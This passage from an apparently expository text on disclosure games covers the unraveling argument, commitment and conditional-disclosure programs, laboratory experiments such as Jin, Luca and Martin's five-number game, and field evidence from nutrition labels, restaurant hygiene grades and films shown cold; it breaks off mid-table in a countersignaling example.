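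Scoring silence at 0 makes every sender with evidence disclose it, but it nearly triples the error, all of which comes from senders who have no evidence. The error is twice the 0.083 that results from ignoring all evidence and always estimating 0.5. Assuming the worst is therefore not the most accurate response when a silent sender may have nothing to disclose.

How much accuracy is lost by scoring silence at 0 depends on how often silence is innocent. The error is 73 percent higher than under the best rule at *p* = 0.9, and 21 percent higher at *p* = 0.99. The calculation also treats *p* as fixed, but if senders can obtain evidence at a reasonable cost, a harsh rule may lead more of them to do so, as it did when sellers were deciding whether to pay for an inspection.

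Hart and colleagues applied their theorem to the right to remain silent. In the United States, a rule based on the Fifth Amendment bars judges and juries from holding a defendant's silence against him, while an English law of 1994 allows them to do so in some circumstances. They argued that courts should be allowed to draw inferences from silence, because the best policy a court could commit to would include them. The inference should account for the chance that a silent person has no evidence. The dean pays a silent professor 50, which is less than the 60 that someone without evidence is worth, but much more than the 30 that someone with bad evidence is worth. The argument leaves out other purposes of the right, such as protecting suspects from pressure to confess.

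### When commitment does help

The result depends on every sender wanting a higher response. Hart and colleagues changed the example so that a professor is equally likely to be worth 60 and have no evidence or to be worth 30 and have bad evidence. Professors with bad evidence want a salary as close to 50 as possible, because a higher one would bring duties they dislike. Without commitment, they hide their evidence and the dean pays everyone 45, which is always too high or too low by 15. If he commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 70 for none, they are willing to show it, since both salaries are 20 away from the one they want. He then pays them correctly and overpays the others by 10. He needs the commitment because, once a professor has shown nothing, he would rather pay her 60.

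Commitment can also help when the sender's message isn't hard evidence. In *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer (2020) described a manager whose boss will close her branch if he thinks it isn't viable. One in three branches isn't viable. A manager would normally invest in new equipment only if her branch was viable, but she cares most about keeping it open. If the boss can see whether she invests, managers of failing branches will invest too. He then learns nothing, keeps every branch open and is right two thirds of the time.

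The boss does better if he sees less. Suppose a middle manager watches the branches for him and alerts him to only half of those that don't invest. Managers of failing branches are then willing not to invest, and the boss is right five times in six. He could get the same result by committing to close only half of the branches that don't invest, but a boss who saw every decision would not keep that promise, because he would know they were all failing.

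### Equilibria that groups of senders would overturn

In many disclosure games, the receiver's favorite equilibrium is only one of several, and it may depend on the receiver interpreting silence in an odd way. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) illustrates this with a centrist incumbent running for reelection who knows whether a left-wing or a right-wing challenger would be better for the country. Each challenger is equally likely to be the better one. A voter gets 1 from the better challenger, 0 from the worse one and 0.9 from the incumbent. If the incumbent reveals what she knows, she loses. If she says nothing and the voter still thinks the challengers are equally likely to be better, he reelects her.

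There is nevertheless an equilibrium in which the voter learns the truth. He takes silence as a sign that, say, the left-wing challenger is better and votes for that challenger, so the incumbent gains nothing by keeping quiet. But she could tell him, "I would say nothing whatever I knew, so don't read anything into it." This claim is credible because she would gain in both cases if he believed it.

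Gieczewski and Titova call an equilibrium *coalition-proof* if no group of types can overturn it with such an announcement. The announcement succeeds only if it makes every member of the group better off when the receiver interprets it correctly, and no type outside the group is both able and willing to join. This test extends Farrell's by letting the group use several messages, including ones senders already use. In the election, only the equilibrium in which the incumbent always stays silent is coalition-proof.

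In evidence games, however, Gieczewski and Titova proved that every truth-leaning equilibrium is coalition-proof, so the receiver gets the outcome he would have chosen with commitment even if groups of senders can coordinate against him. In the car sale with *p* = 0.5, for instance, sellers without a report would gain by setting themselves apart from those hiding one, but sellers with bad reports could join any such group and would want to. Some games outside this class have no coalition-proof equilibrium.

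### Disclosure that depends on the other side

A sender may be willing to prove what she knows only if she can control what the receiver does with the proof. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses the example of two countries on the verge of war. A challenger offers to divide a territory, and a defender accepts the offer or fights. The challenger doesn't know how strong the defender's army is. The defender also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who assessed its army would find out where.

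To put numbers on this, let the territory be worth 100 and let war cost each side 10. A strong defender wins with probability 0.8, so it expects 70 from a war, and a weak one wins with probability 0.3 and expects 20. The challenger thinks one defender in five is strong. If it offers 70, every defender accepts, and it keeps 30. If it offers 20, a weak defender accepts but a strong one fights, and the challenger gets

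0.8 · 80 + 0.2 · 10 = 66

on average. It therefore offers 20 and goes to war whenever the defender is strong.

A strong defender could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspection would also reveal the location of its weak point. Suppose that in a surprise attack on that point, the challenger would gain 5 and the defender would lose 30, while the challenger would lose 10 by attacking the wrong place. The challenger won't attack on a guess, but it will if it knows the location. A strong defender that admitted inspectors would get an offer of 70 and then lose 30 in the attack, so it prefers to fight, even though inspection is free and the evidence would be conclusive.

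Suppose each country instead hands its decisions to a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. The defender's program admits inspectors only if the challenger's program will leave the weak point alone, offer 75 to a strong defender and offer 20 to a weak one. The countries then avoid war. A strong defender gets 75 instead of 70, a weak one still gets 20, and the challenger's average rises from 66 to 69. A promise to offer 75 to strong defenders would not work without the inspection, because weak defenders would claim to be strong. If inspectors could assess the army without finding the weak point, ordinary disclosure might be enough.

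DiGiovanni and Clifton built on *program equilibrium*, an idea that Moshe Tennenholtz applied in 2004 to the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, neither gains by submitting anything else. Conditional disclosure works similarly. Each player's program reveals that player's private information to players who run the agreed program, then plays its part in an agreed plan. If one player runs something else, the others share their information only among themselves and punish that player.

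They proved a *folk theorem*, a result about which outcomes some equilibrium can produce. Here, these include any feasible outcome that gives every player, whatever its type, at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it without revealing their own types. An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges allowed conditional commitments but didn't let players prove their types, so it also required that nobody would gain by lying about their type. Proof removes that requirement, so outcomes that waste nothing become possible even where private information would otherwise prevent them. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will reach such an outcome. War can still be an equilibrium, and the two countries would have to agree on one of the many ways to divide the gains from avoiding it.

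Programs that cooperate only with exact copies are fragile, since a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that tests how the other one behaves. It runs the other program to see whether it would disclose and cooperate, but that program may be running the first one to find out the same thing, and the two could go on forever. To stop this, each program discloses and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε* at each level of simulation, and a shared random signal makes copies do so together. A player who exploits this can gain at most

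*u* · [1/(1 − *ε*)² − 1],

where *u* is the highest payoff in the game. With *ε* = 0.01, that is about 2 percent of *u*.

All of this assumes far more transparency than a disclosure game does. A player has to show that the program it shares is the one that makes its decisions, and it has to share that program without letting the other side read its private information in the code. It could keep the code for its strategy separate from the private information. Alternatively, AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed environment, where the copies can inspect each other and report only what both programs agree to disclose. The environment would delete its contents if a copy tried to pass on anything else.

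DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could do this, and presented their model as an ideal standard for bargaining without a trusted third party. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, so systems trained by different developers may be unable to verify each other's commitments unless the developers coordinate.

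## Laboratory tests with people

The proof of full disclosure relies on six assumptions, and experimenters can guarantee the first five in a laboratory. Most of these experiments test the sixth, that receivers work out what silence means, because it depends on the participants.

### How naive receivers raise the threshold

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 and every sender has evidence. A share *n* of receivers are naive, so they keep their earlier estimate of ½ when a sender is silent. The others draw the right inference. If senders with qualities below *x* are silent, these receivers estimate *x*/2. The sender can't tell the two kinds of receiver apart, and her payoff is their average estimate, so the disclosure threshold has to equal that average:

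*x* = *n* · ½ + (1 − *n*) · *x*/2.

The solution is

*x* = *n*/(1 + *n*).

The threshold is 0.17 if one receiver in five is naive and 0.33 if half are. It stays above 0 even though the other receivers reason correctly, because a sender with poor quality might still meet a naive one.

The formula is the same as the one for senders who may have no evidence, with *n* in place of √(1 − *p*). The threshold is therefore 0.09 whether one receiver in ten is naive or one sender in a hundred has no evidence. But when senders may have no evidence, the receiver's estimate of a silent sender is right on average. Naive receivers overestimate silent senders, by 0.42 on average if *n* is 0.2.

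In 2005, Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a related idea, *cursed equilibrium*. A cursed receiver knows how often senders stay silent but underestimates how much their silence depends on what they know. After silence, his belief is a weighted average of his earlier belief and the correct one. If the weight on his earlier belief is *n*, his estimate is *n* · ½ + (1 − *n*) · *x*/2, which leads to the same threshold. Senders therefore disclose as much to a group in which everyone is 20 percent cursed as to one in which a fifth of the receivers are completely naive. Distinguishing the two descriptions requires data on individual receivers.

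With grades from 1 to 5, a naive receiver estimates a silent sender's grade at 3. If senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent, the other receivers estimate 1.5, so the average estimate is 1.5 + 1.5*n*, where *n* is the share of receivers who are naive. A sender with a 2 then does better by staying silent if more than a third of receivers are naive.

### Five secret numbers

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this version of the game on 324 people, most of them undergraduates, at a Harvard Business School laboratory. Each person played 45 rounds. In every round, a computer paired the players at random and drew a secret number from 1 to 5 for each pair. The sender saw the number and had to either report it truthfully or skip. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Everyone knew that the five numbers were equally likely and that a blank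 screen meant the sender had chosen not to report.

The receiver earned 110 − 20|*a* − *t*|^1.4 units, where *a* was his guess and *t* the number, so he earned the most by guessing correctly. The sender earned 110 − 20(5 − *a*)^1.4 units, whatever the number was. She earned 110 if he guessed 5, 57 if he guessed 3, and 17 if he guessed 2, and she lost 29 if he guessed 1. The players could read these payoffs from a table. In the only sequential equilibrium, senders report every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 when the screen is blank.

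The experiment had three versions. In the first, 114 people stayed in one role throughout and got no feedback on the results of each round. In the second, 120 people also got no feedback, but the computer assigned their roles at random each round. In the third, the computer again assigned roles at random, and after every round the 90 participants learned the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own payoff.

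In the 2018 working-paper version, Jin and colleagues report that senders disclosed 11.0 percent of 1s, 44.5 percent of 2s, 81 percent of 3s and more than 90 percent of 4s and 5s. Unraveling therefore started as the theory predicts but stalled at 2.

| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 2s that senders disclosed | 42% | 43% | 50% |
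| Share of 2s that receivers thought senders disclosed | 27% | 28% | 32% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average guess that senders expected | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.62 |

Without feedback, receivers guessed above 2 on average when the sender was silent, so a sender whose number was 2 gained by withholding it. Disclosing it would have earned her 17 units, whereas silence earned her 38 if the receiver guessed 2.5 and 57 if he guessed 3. Silence earned her less than disclosure only if he guessed below 2.

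Senders seem to have understood this. After the last round, the researchers asked them what receivers had guessed on average after silence. In the two versions without feedback, their answers were close to the true average. More than 85 percent of senders' decisions were consistent with their answers, with senders disclosing numbers above the guess they expected and withholding numbers below it.

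Receivers were less accurate about senders. They thought senders had disclosed about a quarter of 2s, when the true share was over 40 percent, and they underestimated how often senders disclosed 3s. A receiver who makes these mistakes will overestimate a silent sender's number.

In both versions without feedback, the average guess was what it would be if 40 percent of receivers naively guessed 3 and the rest guessed the true average of the silent numbers. That share is more than the third needed to make withholding a 2 worthwhile. With feedback, the equivalent share was 16 percent.

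We can also use the disclosure rates to work out what a receiver should have guessed when a sender stayed silent. In the version with fixed roles, 49 percent of silent senders had a 1, 35 percent had a 2, and the rest had something higher. The best available guess was 1.5, which would have earned 95 units on average. A completely skeptical receiver, who always guessed 1, would have earned 92, and a naive one, who always guessed 3, would have earned 75. Complete skepticism was therefore slightly too pessimistic about these senders, but it would have earned only about 3 units less than the best guess.

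The online appendix to the published article gives the same figures for the version with changing roles and no feedback, and also reports a replication at New York University. There, Jin and colleagues found that when senders stayed silent, 212 people guessed 2.08 on average, while the true average was 1.63. They were more skeptical than the people at Harvard, but senders also withheld fewer high numbers, so they overestimated silent senders' numbers by almost the same amount.

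### Why receivers guessed too high

A receiver might guess high for reasons other than naivete, such as misunderstanding the rules or feeling sorry for the sender, who lost money when he correctly guessed 1. To separate these effects, Jin and colleagues looked at rounds in which the sender reported her number, so the receiver had nothing to infer. Some receivers still guessed wrong. After setting aside a few who did so most of the time, the researchers estimated that 5 to 11 percent of the remaining guesses were random, depending on the version, and that about 4 percent were generous.

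These rates weren't high enough to explain the guesses after silence. A model with only confusion and generosity missed the typical error for each number by more than 1.2 on average, while a model that also let receivers be partly naive missed by less than 0.25. The researchers couldn't estimate the overall degree of naivete precisely, because receivers could guess only in half steps, and many different beliefs lead to the same guess. For the version with fixed roles, anything from 4 to 59 percent fitted the data equally well. When the researchers estimated naivete for each individual, most people were close to either completely naive or not naive at all. This suggests a mixture of two kinds of receiver more than a population in which everyone is moderately cursed.

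Risk aversion could also raise guesses, because a guess nearer the middle of the range avoids the largest errors. But in the appendix Jin and colleagues calculated that even a fairly cautious receiver should have raised his guess only from 1.62 to 1.67. They also asked 26 people to repeat an earlier guess with no sender to gain or lose by it. If generosity had been keeping guesses high, the new guesses should have been lower. They were about 0.2 higher, though in so small a group this could easily be chance.

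Raising the stakes did not improve receivers' guesses by a statistically significant amount. Some receivers guessed one more silent sender's number for ten times the usual payoff. On average, they lost 9 percent of what the best guess would have earned them, compared with 11 percent in the ordinary rounds. Senders offered the same increase did make significantly better decisions.

In the versions with changing roles, the same people were both senders and receivers. As senders they disclosed most 3s and almost half of 2s, but as receivers they underestimated how often other senders did the same. Having decided which numbers to report a few minutes earlier should have helped them interpret a blank screen. Jin and colleagues suggest that the receiver has the harder problem. A sender knows her number and only needs to predict one guess, while a receiver has to consider each of the five numbers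 and work out whether a sender would have withheld it.

A wider range of numbers made little difference. In extra sessions with 84 people and secret numbers from 1 to 10, receivers guessed 3.42 on average after silence, while the withheld numbers averaged 2.62. By the earlier calculation, a gap of this size would arise if 28 percent of receivers were naive. Senders disclosed 41 percent of 3s and 71 percent of 4s, so most of them again seem to have stayed silent only when their number was below the guess they could expect.

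### Learning from mistakes

Feedback eventually made receivers almost as skeptical as they should have been. The table uses figures from Jin and colleagues to compare the average guess after silence with the true average as the experiment progressed.

| Rounds | No feedback, fixed roles: guess / true average | Feedback, changing roles: guess / true average |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | 2.33 / 1.81 | 2.19 / 1.90 |
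| 16–30 | 2.21 / 1.78 | 1.90 / 1.62 |
| 31–45 | 2.18 / 1.59 | 1.50 / 1.46 |

With feedback, unraveling happened step by step over the rounds. Receivers learned they had guessed too high and lowered their next guess. Senders with a 2 then gained less from silence, and more of them disclosed their number, which made silence a stronger sign of a low number. By the last 15 rounds, the average guess was well below 2, so senders with a 2 no longer gained by withholding it.

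People who got feedback improved even though each interpreted a blank screen only seven or eight times on average. Receivers with fixed roles and no feedback interpreted one about fifteen times each and improved much less. Changing roles can't explain the difference, because people who changed roles without feedback were still guessing 0.42 too high in the last 15 rounds.

Statistics about other people's decisions did not work as a substitute. After round 45, the researchers showed people in both versions with changing roles how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, so they could calculate the average withheld number. Over the next five rounds, neither guesses nor disclosure rates changed significantly, and if anything guesses rose slightly. In an early summary of the project for VoxEU, the researchers had called such statistics effective and a realistic policy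 for markets. Their later analysis is much less encouraging, although five rounds may be too few to show a small improvement.

What people learn may also be quite specific to the game they played. In *Strategic Reasoning in Persuasion Games* (Li and Schipper, 2020), some participants played 15 rounds with two possible quality levels and then 15 rounds with four, while others had four levels throughout. The first group should have had an advantage in the harder game if they had grasped the general argument for unraveling in the simpler one, but there was no sign of this. There was also only weak evidence that participants learned much within a game.

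### When buyers bid against each other

The earliest of these experiments gave the theory more support. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions* (Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey, 1989), a seller knew the quality of an item and several buyers bid for it. The seller could reveal the quality or make the buyers bid blind. A model in which buyers assume the worst about blind items predicted behavior well, but only after some time. Both the quality of the blind items and the prices buyers paid for them fell step by step, as they did in the sessions with feedback at Harvard. By the end, the items tended to go to the buyers who valued them most.

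Competition between buyers doesn't obviously explain this result. In an auction, the highest bid wins, so one naive buyer is enough to make silence profitable. If each of four buyers is naive with probability 0.2, at least one is naive 59 percent of the time. Competition could therefore make matters worse at first. But the naive buyer is also the one who ends up with the bad item, and if he then finds out what he bought, he gets the kind of lesson that worked at Harvard. Jin and colleagues avoided auctions because bidders make other well-known mistakes, which could affect what sellers disclose.

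Robert Forsythe, Russell Lundholm and Thomas Rietz compared hard evidence with cheap talk in another laboratory market in 1999. When sellers could only disclose true information or stay silent, their reports converged toward full disclosure. When sellers could say anything, there was more trade than the theory predicts, partly because buyers believed too much of what they were told. Preventing sellers from lying helped buyers in this experiment.

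### When only one inference is needed

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, compared hard evidence, cheap talk and Bayesian persuasion in one experiment. Their 2019 working paper describes 384 New York University students who played 25 rounds, with full feedback after each. The computer drew a ball from an urn holding two blue balls and one red ball. The receiver earned $2 for guessing its color correctly, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red.

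The sender first announced what she planned to say for each color of ball. She then saw the ball and could secretly change her plan, but there was a known chance that the computer would carry out the original one anyway. A higher chance meant she was more committed. In half of the sessions she could only state the true color or stay silent, and in the other half she could name either color.

To measure how much information the senders gave, Fréchette and colleagues calculated the correlation between the ball's color and the guess of an ideal receiver who knew how the senders behaved. A correlation of 1 means this receiver always learns the color, and 0 means he learns nothing about it.

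| Chance that the announced plan is binding | Hard evidence: predicted / observed | Cheap talk: predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.57 / 0.84 | 0.50 / 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.34 |

The top row is closest to an ordinary disclosure game. Senders with evidence came close to full disclosure, and those who had a red ball and could still change their plan revealed it about 95 percent of the time. These results seem to support the theory much more strongly than those of the five-number experiment.

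However, the game hardly tests whether receivers are skeptical. A receiver knows from the start that the ball is red with probability one third, so even if he ignores the meaning of silence, he should guess blue, as a skeptic would. A sender with a red ball therefore has to reveal it to either kind of receiver. With five numbers, a naive receiver guesses 3 after silence, so senders with a 1 or a 2 can gain by staying silent. Together, the two experiments suggest that people are good at the first step of the unraveling argument but have trouble with the later ones.

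In the bottom row, the sender's plan is always binding, like that of the dealer who could commit to a test in advance. Her best plan with hard evidence is to say nothing about a red ball and to reveal half of the blue ones. When she is silent, the ball is then as likely to be red as blue, so the receiver is willing to guess red. She wins two thirds of the time, compared with one third if she reveals everything. But many senders revealed much more than was best for them, so the correlation was 0.77 instead of 0.50.

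Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of this to *commitment blindness*: some senders acted as though they could change their plan later. With hard evidence, such a sender reveals good news that she would do better to leave out of her plan. With cheap talk, she says "red" whatever the color, and nobody believes her. This explains how senders can disclose too much with hard evidence and too little with cheap talk. It also explains why receivers were better informed when senders could not lie, even with full commitment, when in theory this should have made no difference.

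### Vague statements and longer chains of reasoning

In Li and Schipper's game, the sender is a seller who can make vague statements as long as they are true. Her product has a quality from 1 to 4, and the buyer chooses to buy from 1 to 4 units. The seller earns 4 on each unit sold. The buyer earns the most when the number of units he buys equals the quality. If the quality is 1, for instance, he gets 14 by buying one unit but only 1 by buying four. A seller with a quality of 2 can say "2", "2 or 3", "anything from 1 to 4", or any other set of numbers that includes 2.

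Li and Schipper used this game to count how many steps of reasoning players needed. Suppose the quality can only be 2 or 3. At the first step, the buyer believes a seller who says exactly "3", because she can't lie. At the second, a seller with a 3 says so, since any vaguer statement risks a smaller order. At the third, the buyer realizes this and treats "2 or 3" as 2. With four quality levels, he needs seven steps to treat "anything from 1 to 4" as 1. The argument assumes that players are cautious, meaning they never completely rule out a response that could still make sense. A cautious buyer always gives some weight to the lowest quality a statement allows, so there is no need to assume skepticism separately.

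Over 30 rounds, most behavior was consistent with relatively high levels of reasoning, which surprised Li and Schipper because experiments with other games had usually found low levels. Unraveling was slightly more common with two quality levels than with four, but the difference was not significant. Participants who scored higher on Raven's matrices, a test of abstract reasoning, also showed higher levels of reasoning in the game, though the effect was small.

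Buyers in their experiment may not have gone through all seven steps. Someone who always buys the smallest number of units that a statement allows, out of simple distrust, makes exactly the same choices. Such distrust may also partly explain why receivers did better here than at Harvard, since a distrustful buyer can see the worst case in "2 or 3" but not on a blank screen. However, vague statements don't reliably help. In an earlier experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia, Eric van Damme and Jan Potters, senders with middling information sometimes gave vague messages, and receivers failed to draw the right conclusions from them.

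Senders can also fail to disclose fully even when receivers aren't naive. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann found in 2015 that people become less likely to reveal their information as the number of reasoning steps they need increases. In their labor-market experiment, a computer played the employer and always responded in the same way, so the players couldn't have been exploiting a gullible receiver. Players with the best information had an obvious reason to reveal it, but those with worse information had a reason to do so only if they expected players with better information to reveal theirs, and many of them kept quiet.

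In the Harvard experiment, senders with a 2 had good reason to stay silent because receivers guessed too high. In the labor-market experiment, some players stayed silent even though they would have earned more by revealing their information. A low disclosure rate alone doesn't show whether silence was profitable or a mistake, so it was useful that the Harvard experiment also recorded guesses and asked both sides about their beliefs.

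### When the worst case is less clear

In most of these experiments, the sender always wanted a higher guess, so the receiver knew to suspect the lowest number that a message allowed. Hagenbach and Perez (2018), in *Communication with evidence in the lab*, varied the sender's aims. In some of their games, but not others, the types' wishes to pass for one another formed a cycle. Senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, while the rest used vague messages. Receivers did better in games without a cycle, and senders did better in games with one. The theory of worst-case types predicts this pattern, since a receiver facing a cycle has no safe way to interpret a vague message. But Hagenbach and Perez found that a model in which players rule out obviously bad strategies step by step explained most of the data without assuming an equilibrium.

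A receiver should guess differently when the sender might have no evidence. King and Wallin studied a laboratory market in 1991 in which the seller of an asset might not know its quality, and John Dickhaut and colleagues later extended this to sellers with partial information. Silence is harder to judge in such a market. If only half of the senders in the five-number game had learned their number, those who knew they had a 1 or a 2 would stay silent, along with everyone who knew nothing, and the silent senders' numbers would average 2.57. The people at Harvard who guessed about 2.25 were too trusting because every sender there had evidence, but the same guess would be too skeptical in this version of the game.

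Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested games based on those of Glazer and Rubinstein, in which the sender makes two claims and the receiver can verify only one. In some games the receiver chose which claim to check, and in others the sender chose. Receivers were more likely to see the sender's best evidence when the sender chose, but they didn't earn significantly more or less. The rule Glazer and Rubinstein derived for the receiver was close to the best response to what senders actually did.

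Senders can also make a true report hard to understand, which a rule against silence would not prevent. Fréchette and colleagues note in their review that two later experiments, by Jin, Luca and Martin and by Geoffroy de Clippel and Kareen Rozen, found evidence that senders deliberately obscure facts that receivers could in principle verify.

Even receivers who know what silence means don't always want to believe it. In experiments where the hidden information bears on receivers' self-image, they are less skeptical than usual when the skeptical conclusion would hurt them, but no more skeptical than they are about neutral information when it would flatter them. For example, an employee whose manager is always eager to pass on praise should take her silence about his work as a bad sign, but he may prefer to think she has nothing to report. The share of naive receivers may therefore depend on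 the topic as well as the people.

### Conditions outside the laboratory

The receivers at Harvard knew that the sender had the number, could have reported it for free and had chosen not to. An ordinary customer may know less. A customer who has never heard of a quality rating won't notice that it is missing, so he affects the seller in the same way as a naive customer. Suppose 40 percent of customers who know about the rating are naive, as the simple calculation suggests for people without feedback. If all customers know about the rating, the threshold is 0.29. If half don't, 70 percent of all customers behave naively, and the threshold rises to 0.41.

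The experiments left out several things that can make people more skeptical. Players were anonymous and almost always changed partners between rounds, so a sender couldn't get a reputation for hiding bad news, and receivers couldn't warn each other about her. Receivers also couldn't ask a silent sender for her number or switch to a sender who had shown hers.

Outside the laboratory, feedback depends on what the sender is hiding. Jin and colleagues point out that people soon discover whether a cereal is crunchy or a T-shirt keeps its color, so the makers of such products may learn that staying silent doesn't help them. But diners usually don't find out how clean a restaurant's kitchen was, and people buy cars and houses too rarely to learn much from their mistakes.

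## Evidence from markets and public ratings

Until the mid-1990s, American food companies could choose whether to print nutrition labels on most products. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act then required labels on nearly all of them, so economists could see what companies that hadn't used labels had been withholding. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) combined salad dressing labels with supermarket scanner data from before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, and most of the fattier dressings didn't.

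A shopper could therefore infer that an unlabeled dressing wasn't low in fat, but not how much fat it had, because unlabeled dressings varied widely. Unraveling had begun but stopped early, even though companies could disclose cheaply and credibly. Once every dressing had a label, sales of the fattest ones fell significantly.

That fall doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive. Suppose three unlabeled dressings contain 10, 15 and 20 grams of fat per serving, and shoppers correctly assume an average of 15. When the labels appear, the 20-gram dressing will lose customers and the 10-gram one will gain some, even though shoppers had been right on average. If shoppers had assumed 8 grams, because that was the average for all dressings, all three would lose customers. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether the previously unlabeled dressings lost customers as a group.

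Germany made a similar change in 2014, when it began requiring home sellers to include energy ratings in their advertisements. Manuel Frondel, Andreas Gerster and Colin Vance compared asking prices before and after the change in *The Power of Mandatory Quality Disclosure* (2020). They found that the requirement lowered asking prices for homes whose owners would otherwise have left the rating out. This suggests that those owners had been gaining from withholding it, though asking prices show what sellers hope to get rather than what buyers believe. The rule applied only if the home already had an energy certificate when the advertisement appeared, so a buyer who saw no rating still couldn't be sure that the seller had one to hide.

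### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to introduce hygiene grades. From January 1998, inspectors gave each restaurant they visited a card with an A for a score of at least 90, a B for 80 to 89 or a C for 70 to 79. Below 70, the card showed the score itself. Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could decide whether to make restaurants display the card. In cities that hadn't yet done so, restaurants got the same inspection and card, but owners could choose not to display it.

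Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* used these differences to compare compulsory and voluntary disclosure. The data were inspection scores and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no measurable effect on its revenue. The table shows their estimates of what changed afterward.

| | Restaurant had to post its card | Restaurant could choose |
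|---|---|---|
| Inspection score | +4.4 points | +3.25 points |
| Revenue with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue with a B | +0.7% | Not significantly different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | −1% | Not significantly different from an A |

Restaurants' scores rose almost as much when disclosure was voluntary as when it was compulsory. We would expect this if unraveling made a disclosure requirement unnecessary, but owners in cities without a requirement may have been preparing for one. By the end of 1998, 80 percent of the restaurants were in cities that had adopted the requirement. Jin and Leslie therefore didn't regard the similar increases as strong evidence either way.

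The revenue figures support the theory less well. An A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B where posting was compulsory, but diners didn't clearly reward an A over a B or a C where it was voluntary. Jin and Leslie suggested that news coverage had led diners to think every restaurant had to post its card. Diners would then have assumed that a restaurant without a card was still waiting for an inspection, so a restaurant with a B could hide its card and pass for an A.

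This resembles Dye's model, in which senders with bad evidence hide among those with none, except that these diners may have misjudged how many restaurants hadn't yet received a card. On an average day in the first quarter of 1998, about 85 percent hadn't, but by the fourth quarter that share had fallen to 4 percent. Diners could reasonably excuse a missing card in January, but they had much less reason to do so by December.

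The grades were also not completely hard evidence. After the cards were introduced, unusually many restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short.

Jin and Leslie's study is best known for its estimate that compulsory posting reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent, which later research has overturned. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, obtained hospital records for 1983 to 2009, whereas the original study covered only 1995 to 1999. The longer series showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and that admissions in Los Angeles had been falling since 1994. When they applied the original method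 to Southern Californian counties that hadn't changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. They did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue.

### Films that critics don't see in advance

Film studios usually show a new film to critics before it opens, so that reviews appear by the first weekend. Sometimes a studio withholds the film from critics, which is known as a *cold opening*. Cold openings are a good test of what audiences infer from silence because critics review the film once it is out. Researchers can use those reviews to measure the quality the studio was hiding and compare it with ticket sales.

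Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released films in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012). Films withheld from critics before release took 10 to 30 percent more in American cinemas than similar films that critics had seen in advance. The researchers found no such gain in foreign cinemas or DVD sales, which usually come later, when reviews are available. If audiences had correctly judged the average quality of withheld films, the worst of these films would have gained from being withheld and the best would have lost. An average gain suggests that some filmgoers overestimated the quality of withheld films as a group, as receivers did in the laboratory.

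However, studios don't choose films for cold openings at random. A studio might withhold a film whose fans will turn up on the first weekend whatever the critics write, and that film would do well even if nobody misread the lack of reviews. If withholding a film is worth this much, it is also odd that studios showed most of their films to critics. They may have underestimated filmgoers' naivete, or the gain may apply only to the kinds of film they withheld.

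### When the best stay silent

Many of the restaurants that stayed silent in Maricopa County, Arizona, were among the best, unlike the silent senders discussed so far, who mostly had something to hide. In 2011 the county introduced voluntary grade cards for restaurants. Inspectors still visited every kitchen, and the county put the details of each inspection online, but the owner decided whether to receive a letter grade and post it. Benjamin Bederson, Ginger Jin, Phillip Leslie and two colleagues examined inspections of 23,863 food businesses between 2007 and 2013. The American Economic Association summarizes their results in *When less is more* (2018).

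Only 58 percent of restaurants chose to have a grade. As the theory predicts, the disclosure rate fell with each step down from A to D. But within the A range, 67 percent of restaurants near the bottom disclosed, compared with 60 percent of those at the top. The card showed only the letter, so restaurants with nearly perfect scores got the same card as those that had barely earned an A.

The researchers attributed this to *countersignaling*, in which the best types stay silent because other signs already show their quality. In Maricopa, the other sign was Yelp reviews, which tended to be better for restaurants with better hygiene grades. A diner who saw excellent reviews and no card might conclude that the restaurant didn't need to advertise its grade.

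Harbaugh and To worked out when this can be an equilibrium. Suppose a restaurant's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it can get a certificate if its quality is at least 0.4. Each diner has seen one review, which is good with probability *q*³ for a restaurant of quality *q*. A restaurant of quality 0.5 gets a good review one time in eight, and a restaurant of quality 0.95 about six times in seven.

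In one equilibrium, restaurants with qualities between 0.4 and 0.87 post the certificate. Those below 0.4 can't, and those above 0.87 choose not to. A diner who understands this makes the following estimates:

| | Diner saw a good review | Diner saw a bad review |
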